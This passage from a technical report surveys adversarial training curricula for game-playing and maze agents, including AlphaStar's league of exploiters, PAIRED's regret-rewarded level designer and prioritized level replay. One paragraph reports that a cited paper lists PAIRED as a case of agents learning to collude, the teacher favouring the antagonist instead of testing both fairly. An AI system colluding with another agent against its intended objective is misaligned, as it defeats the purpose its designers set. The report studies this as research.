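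### Why the latest opponent is not enough

Ordinary self-play can cycle, because a student that plays only its current self may forget how to beat earlier versions. For example, suppose a student learns rock-paper-scissors by always training a best response to its latest policy. If it starts with rock, it will switch to paper, then scissors, then back to rock, even though each new policy beats the previous one. This can happen because the game is *non-transitive*, meaning that paper beats rock and rock beats scissors, but paper loses to scissors.

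*Fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, plays the best response to the average of all past play. In rock-paper-scissors, if the player starts with rock and keeps its current move whenever two responses are equally good, its first ten moves are one rock, three papers and six scissors. Against that mixture, rock wins 0.3 per game on average. Each run of the same move is longer than the last, because the average becomes harder to shift. After 1,306 moves, the shares are 31% rock, 33% paper and 36% scissors, and the best response wins only 0.023 per game. The shares approach the equilibrium of one third each.

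*Fictitious self-play* (FSP) applies fictitious play to learning agents. In the version that Vinyals and colleagues describe, the student trains against frozen copies of all earlier policies, each chosen equally often. In a two-player zero-sum game, the mixture of these policies converges to an equilibrium if the responses are good enough, but the newest policy on its own is not guaranteed to.

### Policy-Space Response Oracles

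Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, showed that several of these methods are versions of one loop, which they call Policy-Space Response Oracles (PSRO). Starting from a population with one random policy per player, it repeats four steps:

1. Play the policies against each other and record the average results in a payoff table.
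2. Compute a mixture over the policies from that table.
3. Use reinforcement learning to train an approximate best response to opponents drawn from the mixture.
4. Add the new policy to the population.

The rule in step 2 determines the method. Putting all the weight on the newest policy gives the cycling method above, and equal weights give fictitious play. If the mixture is a Nash equilibrium of the table, the loop is an older algorithm called double oracle. In rock-paper-scissors, double oracle starting from rock adds paper. With only rock and paper in the table, the equilibrium is to always play paper, so it adds scissors next. With all three, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new response can gain anything. Double oracle therefore finishes after two additions, but only by adding every move in the game to the table, which would be impossible in a large game.

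Lanctot and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit to their training partners. They trained pairs of agents in a laser-tag game, then matched agents from training runs that differed only in their random seeds. The pair's combined reward fell by 34% on a small map and by 72% on a larger one. With a parallel approximation of PSRO, the drops were 5.5% and 15%.

On Leduc poker, PSRO won more against fixed opponents than a neural version of fictitious play did, but it ended up more exploitable. Training against a population can thus improve results against unfamiliar opponents without producing the least exploitable policy.

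### How many opponents a student needs

In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue that the population size needed depends on how good the players already are. They picture a game as a spinning top. Height represents general skill, so higher players usually beat lower ones. Width represents the variety of styles that counter each other at the same skill level. The top is widest at middling skill and narrow at both ends, because few strategies lose to everything and few are close to perfect.

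Czarnecki and colleagues prove that in Go, the middle contains a cycle of at least $2^{1000}$ strategies. In their construction, each player places stones on its own half of the board to signal an identity number, and a table agreed in advance determines who wins. Real players would not use these strategies, but the proof shows how long a learner could in principle keep beating its predecessors without getting any better.

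The argument for populations starts from a simplified game whose strategies fall into layers, where every strategy beats everything in the layers below. Training keeps a population of fixed size and repeatedly replaces one member with a new strategy that beats all the current members. The new strategy can't come from a layer below the best member's. If the population is at least as large as the best member's layer, new strategies can come from that layer only a limited number of times, because each has to beat every member already there, so eventually one must come from a higher layer. The layers shrink towards the top, so a population large enough for the widest layer is also large enough for the layers above it.

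Czarnecki and colleagues tested this on small games such as Connect Four and 3×3 Go, using about 1,000 search-based agents per game. They started with the weakest agents and repeatedly replaced the oldest agent with the weakest one that beat the population on average. Small populations got stuck in cycles. Populations above a critical size reached the strongest strategies in almost every game, but in a purely cyclic artificial game no population was large enough.

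The evidence for StarCraft II itself is weaker. Czarnecki and colleagues used about 900 agents from AlphaStar's training, and they caution that the shape they found partly reflects how those agents were produced. The earliest agents look as if they were trying to lose, because every later agent had trained to beat them.

### AlphaStar's league

Nobody can list every style of play in StarCraft II, so Vinyals and colleagues trained some agents, called exploiters, to find styles that their main agents couldn't handle. The players in their *league* were the agents still learning and frozen copies of earlier ones. For each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg), which have different units, they trained one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters. In this report's terms, the main agents are the students, the exploiters are adversaries, and the exploiters and matchmaking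 rules together are the teacher.

| Agent | Trains against | Adds a frozen copy | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | Current main agents (35% of games); all past players (50%); past main exploiters and old main agents that it can no longer beat (15%) | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
| Main exploiter | Current main agents, with past versions of them mixed in while it wins under 20% of games | After beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | After every copy |
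| League exploiter | All past players | After beating every player in the league in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | After a copy, with probability 25% |

A main exploiter looks for weaknesses in the current main agents, while a league exploiter looks for strategies that no agent in the league can beat. Neither has to play well in general. Resetting an exploiter to a policy that imitates human players encourages it to find a different weakness next time, but also puts it far behind a main agent that has trained for weeks. It therefore plays past versions of the main agents, which are easier to beat, until it catches up.

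The league ran for 44 days, with 32 of Google's AI chips for each of the 12 learning agents, and produced almost 900 players.

### Prioritised matchmaking

Fictitious self-play wastes many games on opponents that the student already beats nearly every time. It also gives a rare but damaging counter-strategy little weight. In a league of 900 players, one such strategy would appear in about one game in 900, and a student could ignore it with almost no effect on its average. *Prioritised fictitious self-play* (PFSP) instead gives each opponent a weight that depends on how often the agent beats it. If $x_i$ is the agent's win rate against opponent $i$, that opponent's share of the games is

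$$P(i) = \frac{f(x_i)}{\sum_j f(x_j)}.$$

The default weight is $f(x) = (1-x)^p$, where a higher $p$ concentrates games on the hardest opponents. If $p = 2$ and the agent beats three opponents in 90%, 60% and 30% of games, their weights are 0.01, 0.16 and 0.49, so they get about 1.5%, 24% and 74% of the games. If the agent then raises its win rate against the hardest opponent from 30% to 70%, the shares become about 4%, 62% and 35%, and it plays the middle opponent most.

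This weighting approximates the maximin rule over the league's existing players so, like maximin, it may favor opponents that are too strong to learn from. For main exploiters and struggling main agents, Vinyals and colleagues use the weight $x(1-x)$, which is highest for an opponent the agent beats half the time. In the example, this weight gives the three opponents 17%, 44% and 39% of games. MAESTRO, a later method that chooses opponents and levels together, also uses past co-players.

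### What each part contributed

Vinyals and colleagues measured the contribution of each component in a smaller version of the experiment, limited to one map, Protoss against Protoss, and at most 10 billion training steps. They computed Elo ratings for the trained agents, using 11,000 games per rating. The test opponents were early agents from the full league and agents that follow particular human strategies.

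With main agents only, the Elo rating was 1,540. Adding main exploiters raised it to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. To assess exploitability, the researchers also compared whole leagues, letting each use its best mixture of members. The three leagues scored 6%, 35% and 62%, respectively. Part of the gain in Elo may come from familiarity with the test opponents, at least half of which came from a league with exploiters.

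Another experiment compared ways of choosing opponents, this time without exploiters. It measured forgetting by the learning agent's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Matchmaking | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious self-play | 1,143 | 69% |
| PFSP | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half PFSP, half self-play | 1,540 | 71% |

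Self-play alone was nearly as strong as the mixture, but it lost more than half its games against some earlier version of itself.

Human data mattered even more than the exploiters. Before league training, the agents learned to imitate players from 971,000 recorded games. During training they were penalized for departing from the imitation policy, and the main agents were rewarded for following openings sampled from human games. Without any human data, the agents' rating was 149, below the 418 of the game's "very easy" built-in bot. Imitation alone gave a rating of 936. This fits the spinning-top account, in which a learner that starts at a higher skill level has fewer styles to cover. Human games also help because random exploration tends to abandon good strategies. A beginner who experiments with aircraft, for example, will usually lose before learning to use them.

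In the full league, the main agents beat more of the held-out human strategies as training went on, while the main exploiters did worse against them. The frozen players formed about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone. The exploiters thus supplied most of the league's variety, while newer main agents consistently beat older ones.

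### Playing against people

Human players were not part of the league, so they are a better test of robustness than league opponents. The final agents played under anonymous accounts on Battle.net, StarCraft II's official online service, which selected their opponents. Each agent played 30 games with a human-like camera view and a limit of 22 actions per five seconds.

| Race | Wins | Rating |
|---|---|---|
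| Protoss | 25 of 30 | 6,275 |
| Terran | 18 of 30 | 6,048 |
| Zerg | 18 of 30 | 5,835 |

All three agents reached Grandmaster, the highest division, and ranked above 99.8% of active players on the European server. The agents trained only by imitation ranked above 84% of them.

These results show that league training carried over to opponents with unfamiliar habits, but Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the results don't directly measure how exploitable AlphaStar is under repeated play. The agents played anonymously, so opponents couldn't study them and come back with a plan. They also played few games for finding rare weaknesses. If one opponent in a hundred used a strategy that always beat AlphaStar, an agent playing 30 games would have a 74% chance of never meeting it. Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, a professional who had played an earlier version, told DeepMind that he could still spot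 some of the system's weaknesses.

The main exploiters' declining results are closer to a test against fresh adversaries, because each exploiter restarts and searches for a weakness. However, the main agents keep learning while it searches, and it has a limited number of steps.

### New exploiters against trained agents

Later researchers have tested frozen agents against new adversaries in other games. *VGC-Bench* (2025) covers competitive Pokémon, in which players choose teams as well as moves. The best agent learned by imitation and then by fictitious play. It won all five games against an intermediate player, two of five against an advanced player, and some games against an expert who had qualified for the world championships. But when exploiters were trained against the strongest agent in each of four settings, every exploiter was winning about 100% of its games after 3 million training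 steps. Strong human players also learned to beat the best agent after enough games in a row, an opportunity that AlphaStar's anonymous opponents didn't have.

*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for league training itself. A new exploiter trained against a frozen league-trained agent succeeded in 94% of games, whichever side the agent played. Almost all the two-player training methods still produced agents that were harder to exploit than the single-player agent they started from. Similarly, KataGo, a superhuman Go program trained by self-play, had a serious weakness.

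*Learning to Contest* (2026) gives better evidence that learned exploiters help. In its task, agents must stop a free-rider from taking more than its share. The exploitability score was 1.20–1.51 after training against a growing pool of exploiters, compared with 1.90–2.24 after training against a fixed adversary and 6 with no protection. The task has more than two players and isn't a zero-sum duel, so the size of the improvement may not carry over to games like StarCraft II.

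None of these experiments tested AlphaStar, so we don't know how exploitable it was. Its long training and human data may have made it harder to exploit than the Pokémon agents, but 90 anonymous games can't establish that.

### Cheaper leagues

Repeating AlphaStar's method takes a lot of computation. *TStarBot-X* (2020), which describes another StarCraft II program, reports that a single exploiter training period of AlphaStar's length took more than ten days with the resources available. It changed the exploiters' roles so that the league kept receiving opponents about as strong as the main agent. *Minimax Exploiter* (2023) keeps the league structure but aims to train main exploiters on less data. For the card game Coup, *Strategy Masking* (2025) drops league exploiters and adds one main exploiter for every 50,000 episodes of main-agent training.

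Smaller leagues are still in use in 2026. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (2026) trains an agent for about 240 million steps, mostly against scripted bots but also against a small PFSP league. It reserves six other scripted bots for testing. *AlphaExploitem* (2026) uses a poker league of fixed size, in which a new agent replaces the lowest-rated member if the new agent's rating is higher. The fixed size saves memory, but a specialist that beats only the current best agent could have a low overall rating and be replaced. The poker agent also trains against deliberately flawed players and its own past versions, which restores some variety.

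Other projects try to reduce the resources PSRO needs. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to use less experience, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) removes the game simulations. In *Code-Space Response Oracles* (2026), language models write the policies as readable code.

Some researchers doubt that a population is necessary. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains only against the current policy, in a strategy game simple enough to run on a single graphics processor. It cites earlier work in which a well-tuned policy-gradient method with a simple regulariser matched or beat PSRO. AlphaStar's comparison partly supports this view, since self-play came within 21 Elo points of the mixed method, but the self-play agent lost the ability to beat its earlier versions. A high rating against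 people would not rule out the same problem in the Generals.io agent.

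## PAIRED: a teacher rewarded for regret

A teacher that builds levels can build one that nobody can solve, whereas even the strongest StarCraft II exploiter has to win under the same rules as the student. Dennis and colleagues designed Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), which removes the teacher's incentive to build unsolvable levels. It rewards the teacher with an estimate of the student's regret, supplied by a second learning agent.

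### Mazes with unreachable goals

Most of the PAIRED experiments use mazes on a grid of 13 × 13 tiles. The teacher is a neural network that places the student's starting point, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time. The student sees only a 5 × 5 patch of the grid and has to find the goal within a time limit.

If the teacher's reward is the negative of the student's return, as in RARL, the teacher does best by walling off the goal. Teachers trained with this minimax reward in these experiments did build such mazes, and a student learns nothing from them.

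Adding more teachers doesn't solve the problem. Dennis and colleagues also trained a population of students against a population of minimax teachers, drawing a new pair for each episode. These students and those trained with domain randomisation learned to solve mazes of about the same length.

### The antagonist

PAIRED adds an *antagonist*, an agent with the same kind of network as the student, which plays the same levels. The teacher's reward on level $\theta$ is the antagonist's return minus the student's:

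$$\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi^P,\pi^A) = U_\theta(\pi^A) - U_\theta(\pi^P).$$

Here $\pi^P$ is the student's policy (P for "protagonist") and $\pi^A$ is the antagonist's. If the teacher walls off the goal, both agents get zero and so does the teacher. To earn anything, it has to build a level on which the antagonist does better than the student. One round of training goes as follows:

1. The teacher builds a level. Its input includes random numbers, so it can build a different maze each time.
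2. The student and the antagonist each play several episodes on that level.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the student's average return.
4. Reinforcement learning updates all three networks. The teacher and the antagonist learn to increase regret, and the student learns to reduce it.

Step 3 uses the antagonist's best return because the antagonist is still learning. Suppose the best achievable return is 0.8, and both agents get it in half of their episodes and zero in the rest. Comparing their equal averages would give a regret of zero, although the student's true regret is 0.4. With four episodes each, the antagonist's best return is 0.8 unless it fails all four times, which happens in one of every 16 rounds on average. The estimate therefore averages 0.35, close to the true value. In an environment where returns depend partly on chance, however,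 the teacher would also be rewarded whenever the antagonist got lucky.

Dennis and colleagues also trained the student and the antagonist on the ordinary maze reward, with only the teacher optimising regret. These agents learned to solve longer mazes, possibly because regret is a noisy signal that depends on how the other agent plays. The transfer results below, however, come from agents that optimised regret themselves.

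### Why the easiest failed level can pay best

A teacher that profits from the student's failures might be expected to build the hardest solvable maze. But the maze reward includes a bonus for speed, and this changes the incentive. An agent that reaches the goal after $M$ steps, with a limit of $T$ steps, earns

$$1 - 0.9\,\frac{M}{T}.$$

With a limit of 250 steps, an antagonist that needs 25 steps in a short maze earns 0.91, and one that needs 150 steps in a long maze earns 0.46. If the student fails both mazes, the short one gives the teacher almost twice as much reward. Regret on the short maze falls as the student improves, and once the student solves it about half the time, the long maze gives more reward and the teacher switches to it.

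Dennis and colleagues compare this to the "zone of proximal development", a term from educational psychology for tasks just beyond what a learner can already do. The argument depends on the speed bonus, because without it the teacher would get the same reward for every level that the antagonist always solves and the student always fails.

The antagonist also has to solve the long maze before the teacher can earn any reward from it. The antagonist learns from the same levels as the student, by the same method, so its early lead comes largely from chance. The teacher then favours the levels where that lead is greatest.

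### What the equilibrium theorem requires

Dennis and colleagues prove that under two conditions, PAIRED's student plays a minimax-regret policy:

$$\pi^P \in \arg\min_{\pi} \; \max_{\theta,\,\pi^A} \; \text{Regret}_\theta(\pi,\pi^A).$$

The conditions are that the three policies form a Nash equilibrium and that the teacher and the antagonist *jointly* best-respond to the student, meaning the pair could not gain even if both changed their policies at once.

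The proof treats the teacher and the antagonist as a single player who chooses both a level and a policy for it. This makes the game two-player and zero-sum, so the minimax theorem applies. Whatever level the combined player picks, it does best by using an optimal policy for that level, and its payoff is then the student's true regret. At equilibrium, the student therefore minimises its largest regret across levels.

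An example shows why the joint condition matters. Suppose the teacher always builds a maze with a walled-off goal, and both agents have learned to stand still. Neither agent can gain by moving, because the goal is unreachable. The teacher can't gain by opening the wall, because both agents would still stand there. This is a Nash equilibrium, but the student has learned nothing useful. It fails the joint condition because the teacher could open the wall while the antagonist learned to walk to the goal.

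Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues prove only that the student does at least as well as the antagonist on every level. Regret can't be positive at equilibrium, because the student could copy the antagonist and bring it to zero. No other level can have positive regret either, because the teacher would switch to it. The two motionless agents satisfy this guarantee, so it is only as strong as the antagonist's performance.

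Two variants of PAIRED give some evidence that coordination between the teacher and the antagonist matters in practice. In one, the antagonist is whichever of two agents is currently doing better, and the other uses populations of agents and teachers, so neither has a fixed antagonist for the teacher to coordinate with. Their students did better on difficult test mazes than students trained with minimax teachers or domain randomisation, but worse than students trained with the original method.

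Coordination between the teacher and the antagonist can also work against the purpose of the method. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) lists PAIRED as a case of agents learning to collude, because the teacher should test both agents fairly but gains by helping the antagonist. This would do no harm if the antagonist were ideal, but the teacher can increase regret by building levels that suit a real antagonist's habits.

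### Results in mazes

PAIRED's teacher built mazes with more walls and longer routes as the agents improved, and its students solved longer mazes than students trained by the other methods.

The results depended on how the teacher placed objects. In an alternative design, the teacher went through the grid and chose what to put on each tile. Its students solved mazes with an average shortest path of about 2 steps, compared with about 15 for the main design. Dennis and colleagues suggest that an untrained tile-by-tile teacher builds mostly impossible mazes. These all have zero regret, so the reward doesn't help the teacher until it finds a solvable maze.

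For the transfer tests, the researchers trained five students per method and gave each of them ten attempts at every test maze. All methods did well on simple layouts, although minimax students were significantly worse when the maze had 50 scattered walls. The gap widened on hand-designed mazes with long routes, two of which were called Labyrinth and Maze:

| Training | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
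| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |
| Minimax teacher | 10% | 0% |
| Domain randomisation | 0% | 0% |

PAIRED clearly did better than the alternatives, but its 18% success rate is still low. That is nine successes in 50 attempts, from only five trained networks. Dennis and colleagues also chose the training settings by testing on a different maze and a different labyrinth. The students never trained on such layouts, but this way of choosing settings favoured students that could cope with them.

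These tests use unseen levels. Dennis and colleagues didn't freeze the students and train a new teacher to find solvable mazes that the students fail. Such a teacher would probably have found some easily, given the 82% failure rate on Maze.

### The hopping robot

The hopping-robot experiment compares PAIRED with a RARL-style adversary. In PAIRED, both agents receive the same torques from the teacher. After 100 iterations of training without disturbances, the teacher's strength rose from 10% to 100% of the robot's own strength over 300 iterations and then stayed at 100%.

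At full strength, the minimax adversary could make the task impossible, and the student's reward fell to zero and stayed there for the rest of training. PAIRED's teacher was just as strong, but it received no reward for a torque that toppled both robots, so it had no incentive to make the task impossible. PAIRED's students also did better when the researchers changed the robot's mass and friction.

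The comparison tests a minimax adversary without a suitable limit on its force. In RARL, that limit is adjustable, and the experiment doesn't show that PAIRED would beat RARL with a well-chosen limit. PAIRED's advantage here is that it needs less tuning.

### How training breaks down

Later researchers often got poor results from PAIRED. *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) attributes this partly to how hard the teacher is to train. The teacher receives no reward until it has finished building a level, so it can't easily tell which walls helped. It also has to choose among 169 positions for each wall, and the value of a level keeps changing as both agents learn.

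In their maze experiments, the teacher gradually settled on a narrow set of designs, a problem known as *entropy collapse*. Its mazes also became emptier as training went on.

In a car-racing game, the student fell behind the antagonist and never caught up. The teacher designed each closed track by placing 12 control points, and it began with tracks that the student handled badly. Only the antagonist learned to drive. Simple tracks then produced high regret, so the teacher could earn a high reward without building harder ones, and after about 2 million steps its tracks became much simpler. After 5 million steps, the student still couldn't drive a simple round track that the antagonist handled easily.

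The teacher generated a round track because its reward favors the easiest level that the student fails. This reward produces a curriculum only if the student can learn from that level, and the student couldn't learn from the round track.

The opposite problem occurs when neither agent can solve a level. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) tested PAIRED on mazes that sometimes require a key. The antagonist had trained on the same levels as the student, so it was also likely to fail on a new kind of obstacle. The estimated regret was then low, so the teacher earned little reward for building such levels, although the student's true regret on them was high. PAIRED's students did extremely poorly on hand-designed mazes that required the key. On standard mazes, PAIRED did about as well as domain randomisation.

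PAIRED also requires more training because the antagonist is a second agent. *PACE* (2026) gives this inefficiency as its reason for replacing the level-building teacher with a rule that selects and replays levels. Training a learned teacher can also require a lot of student training. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (2026) describes a teacher, inspired by PAIRED, that observes a summary of the student's policy. The student has to complete a full block of training on a new level for every example this teacher learns from.

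### Repairs to the teacher and the student

Mediratta and colleagues tested two main remedies. An *entropy bonus* rewards the teacher and both agents for keeping their choices varied. *Behavioural cloning* penalises the student for choosing actions that differ from the antagonist's, so a student that has fallen behind can copy the agent that already drives well. In a mutual version, the antagonist copies the student too.

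They tested the racing students on 20 tracks modelled on Formula 1 circuits, with ten seeds per method, and the maze students on 12 mazes, with five seeds. They compared the results with Robust PLR and ACCEL, which both select levels by estimated regret. The table gives the average return for racing and the average success rate for mazes.

| Training | Racing | Mazes (trained with 25 walls) | Mazes (trained with 0–60 walls) |
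|---|---|---|---|
| Original PAIRED | 26 | 24% | 21% |
| Entropy bonus | 498 | 45% | 52% |
| Student copies antagonist | 129 | 18% | 49% |
| Mutual copying | 220 | 18% | 11% |
| Entropy bonus, student copies | 386 | 59% | 47% |
| Entropy bonus, mutual copying | 641 | 39% | 45% |
| Robust PLR or ACCEL | 531 | 64% | 61% |

The entropy bonus alone accounts for most of the improvement in racing. With mutual copying added, PAIRED beat Robust PLR on 19 of the 20 tracks. In mazes, PAIRED came closer to the level-selection methods but still trailed them on average, and copying without the bonus sometimes made the students worse. In the 25-wall mazes, adding one-way copying to the bonus raised the success rate, but adding mutual copying lowered it. Mediratta and colleagues suggest that the antagonist didn't need to copy the student because the two already performed about equally well.

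No single combination was best in all three settings, so someone using PAIRED on a new task would have to try several. Mediratta and colleagues tuned partly on three of the test tracks and three of the test mazes, so the test scores are not fully independent of the tuning.

The entropy bonus is also less of a departure from PAIRED than it appears in the table. Dennis and colleagues gave their maze teacher an entropy bonus in the transfer experiments, but Mediratta and colleagues' baseline used a later implementation without one. Part of the improvement may therefore come from restoring a setting that the original researchers had already found useful.

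One variant replaced the learned teacher with random edits to stored levels, but still scored levels by the gap between antagonist and student. When the training mazes had 0–60 walls, it reached 50%, about the same as the learned teacher with an entropy bonus and below ACCEL's 61%. In this setting, the remaining shortfall against ACCEL therefore seems to come at least partly from how PAIRED estimates regret.

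### Levels that resemble the real task

Regret, even when estimated accurately, doesn't measure whether a level could occur in practice. In *Grounded Curriculum Learning*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2024) try to correct this for robot navigation. They train a network to compress each example of a realistic environment into 32 numbers and reconstruct the environment from them. The teacher then builds levels by choosing values for these numbers, so its levels resemble the examples. Its reward is regret, as in PAIRED, and it observes the previous task and the student's result. With a fixed probability, the algorithm gives the student one of the original examples instead of a level from the teacher.

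They tested this on a simulated robot that has to cross cluttered spaces without collisions. The robot succeeded in 81.85% of trials, averaged over three runs. The researchers report that this is 6.8% higher than the success rate of CLUTR, another variant of PAIRED, and 6.5% higher than that of a hand-designed curriculum.

The same environment generator produced the "real-world" examples and the test environments in this experiment. CLUTR's students trained only on levels their teacher built, so part of the advantage over CLUTR may come from practising on levels that resemble the tests. The hand-designed curriculum used the same examples, which makes that comparison more informative. Students trained without an automatic teacher drove faster but crashed more often. The study doesn't include a test on a physical robot.

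### Heterogeneous Adversarial Play: rewarding failure again

*Heterogeneous Adversarial Play in Interactive Environments* (2025) goes back to the reward that PAIRED was designed to replace. Its method, HAP, rewards the teacher with the negative of the student's return. In PAIRED, regret discourages the teacher from building unsolvable levels. HAP doesn't need regret for this because its teacher can't build levels. It can only pick from a short list of tasks that the researchers selected in advance, such as "unlock a door with a key" or "make an iron pickaxe", and human players can do tasks at every level of difficulty.

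A solvable task can still be far too hard for a beginner, and a teacher paid for failure would assign it every time. HAP adds three restraints:

- The student practises every task for a while before the teacher takes over.
- The teacher receives an entropy bonus for spreading its choices.
- Each task keeps a minimum probability, so the student doesn't forget what it has learned.

If the student's returns on three tasks are 0.9, 0.4 and 0, a teacher without these restraints always picks the third. With an entropy bonus of weight $\lambda$, it does best by picking each task with probability proportional to $\exp(-R/\lambda)$, where $R$ is the student's return. This has the same form as the behaviour of QARL's careless adversary. For $\lambda = 0.5$, the three tasks get about 10%, 28% and 62% of the practice. The student still spends most of its time on a task it always fails, but it also practises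 tasks that may teach it the necessary skills.

The researchers acknowledge that the teacher's choices sometimes made training collapse, and that they added the entropy bonus and the initial practice to help prevent this. An alternative reward rule in the paper wouldn't solve the problem, because as printed it gives the teacher 0, the highest possible reward, for a task the student always fails.

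The main experiments cover six grid-world tasks in Minigrid and larger sets of tasks in CRAFT and Crafter, two games inspired by Minecraft. Scores are average success rates. DreamerV3, a general-purpose learning algorithm that plans with a learned model of its environment, had the best overall score among the other methods.

| Environment | HAP | DreamerV3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minigrid | 0.527 | 0.493 | 0.747 |
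| CRAFT | 0.562 | 0.516 | 0.802 |
| Crafter (simplified) | 0.723 | 0.697 | 0.850 |

HAP's advantage in Minigrid came mainly from tasks of medium difficulty, where it scored 0.46 against DreamerV3's 0.34. On the hardest tasks it scored 0.20, the same as training in a fixed order from easy to hard. The Crafter result comes from a version of the game that removes the need to survive. On the original game HAP scored 14.3%, slightly below DreamerV3's 14.5% and well below the 19.4% of the best method listed.

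The restraints were essential in Minigrid. Without the entropy bonus, the overall score fell from 0.527 to 0.467, below DreamerV3's. Without minimum probabilities, training often failed to converge, and students forgot simple tasks. The initial practice sped up learning but hardly changed the final score.

The comparison doesn't include PAIRED or any other regret-based teacher, so it can't show which reward is better. The students were also tested on the same tasks they had trained on, so their scores show only how well HAP teaches the tasks on its list. Dennis and colleagues tested a stronger claim by using unseen mazes.

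HAP was also tested on people. Thirty participants, split into three groups, learned a disguised version of Minigrid with either no tutorial, a tutorial designed by experts, or tasks that HAP chose based on each person's results. Both kinds of teaching sped up early learning, and the two taught groups reached similar final scores. But with so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between HAP and the expert tutorial.

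## Robust PLR and ACCEL: choosing and editing levels by estimated regret

PAIRED trains a teacher to build levels, but the teacher often learns badly. Instead of training a teacher, Prioritized Level Replay (PLR) generates levels at random and uses a fixed rule to choose which ones the student replays. Although its levels are also random, a refined version, Robust PLR, beat PAIRED in both mazes and car racing.

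### How PLR picks a level

Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel introduced PLR in *Prioritized Level Replay* (2020). PLR keeps a buffer of promising levels, up to 4,000 in later maze experiments. Before each episode, it either draws a new random level or replays one from the buffer. After the episode, it scores the level by how much the student could still learn there. Once the buffer is full, a new level replaces the stored level with the lowest chance of replay if the new level scores higher.

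The chance of replaying level $i$ depends on its score and on how long ago the student last played it:

$$P(\theta_i) = (1-\rho)\,\frac{(1/\text{rank}_i)^{1/\beta}}{\sum_j (1/\text{rank}_j)^{1/\beta}} + \rho\,\frac{c - C_i}{\sum_j (c - C_j)}.$$

Here $\text{rank}_i$ is 1 for the level with the highest score, 2 for the next, and so on. A lower temperature $\beta$ concentrates replay on the top levels. $C_i$ is the episode in which the student last played level $i$, $c$ is the number of episodes so far, and $\rho$ is the weight on the level's staleness, $c - C_i$.

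Suppose the buffer holds three levels, ranked first, second and third, which the student last played 10, 20 and 70 episodes ago. With $\beta = 0.3$, they get 89%, 9% and 2% of replays on score alone. If $\rho$ is also 0.3, they get 65%, 12% and 23%.

Staleness matters because a level's score reflects how the student did on its last visit to that level, and the student has changed since then. In the 2020 experiments, PLR improved on uniform sampling only when it used both the score and staleness terms.

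Those experiments used Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The student trained on 200 levels of each game and then played unseen ones, with ten training runs per game. PLR increased test returns by an average of 28% over uniform sampling, and the gain was statistically significant in 10 games. In two grid-world tasks, PLR moved from easier to harder levels during training, although it had no information about their difficulty.

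The replay rule is still in use. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) uses it to choose between random and stored levels, and *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses the same mixture of score and staleness.

### Two estimates of regret

Alongside its policy, the student learns a value function $V(s)$, which predicts the return from state $s$ onwards. PLR's original score for a level is the average absolute error of these predictions over an episode. Levels that the student always fails or always solves score low, because it learns to predict the outcome correctly. Levels that it solves some of the time score highest.

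Prediction error isn't regret, however. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021) warn in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* that scoring levels by prediction error can push training towards policies with highly variable results, and they use two other scores that come closer to regret.

*Positive value loss* counts only the steps from which the episode went better than the student predicted:

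$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\max(A_t,\,0), \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + (\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

The term $\delta_k = r_k + \gamma V(s_{k+1}) - V(s_k)$ is the prediction error at step $k$, and $\lambda$ sets the weight given to later errors. The sum $A_t$ runs to the end of the episode. If $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are both 1, $A_t$ is the actual return from step $t$ minus the predicted return.

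*Maximum Monte Carlo* (MaxMC) uses the highest return the student has ever achieved on that level, $R_{\max}$, in place of the actual return:

$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\left(R_{\max} - V(s_t)\right).$$

Take a three-step episode in which the student predicts returns of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9, and suppose the reward comes only at the end. The student's best return on this level so far is 0.8. The scores then depend on how the episode ends:

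| Score | Student succeeds (return 0.8) | Student fails (return 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute prediction error | 0.30 | 0.57 |
| Positive value loss | 0.27 | 0 |
| MaxMC | 0.23 | 0.23 |

In a successful episode, for example, the student might do better than predicted by 0.5 at the first step and 0.3 at the second, but worse by 0.1 at the third. Positive value loss counts the third step as zero and gives (0.5 + 0.3 + 0)/3, or 0.27, while MaxMC includes the shortfall and gives (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.1)/3, or 0.23. A failure doesn't change MaxMC immediately, because the predictions and the record return are still the same.

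If the student now forgets how to solve the level and fails every time, its predictions fall towards zero. MaxMC then rises to 0.8, which is the true regret if 0.8 is the best achievable return, while positive value loss stays at zero. On a level the student has never solved, both scores end up at zero. This is correct if the level is unsolvable, but seriously underestimates the regret if the student hasn't found the solution yet.

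### A generator and a curator

PLR began as a heuristic with no guarantee of robustness. To provide one, Jiang and colleagues placed PLR and PAIRED in a common framework, *dual curriculum design*, in which the student has two teachers: a generator that creates levels and a curator that chooses which levels to replay. PAIRED has a generator trained to maximise regret and no curator. PLR combines a random generator with a curator that selects levels with high estimated regret, and domain randomisation uses only a random generator.

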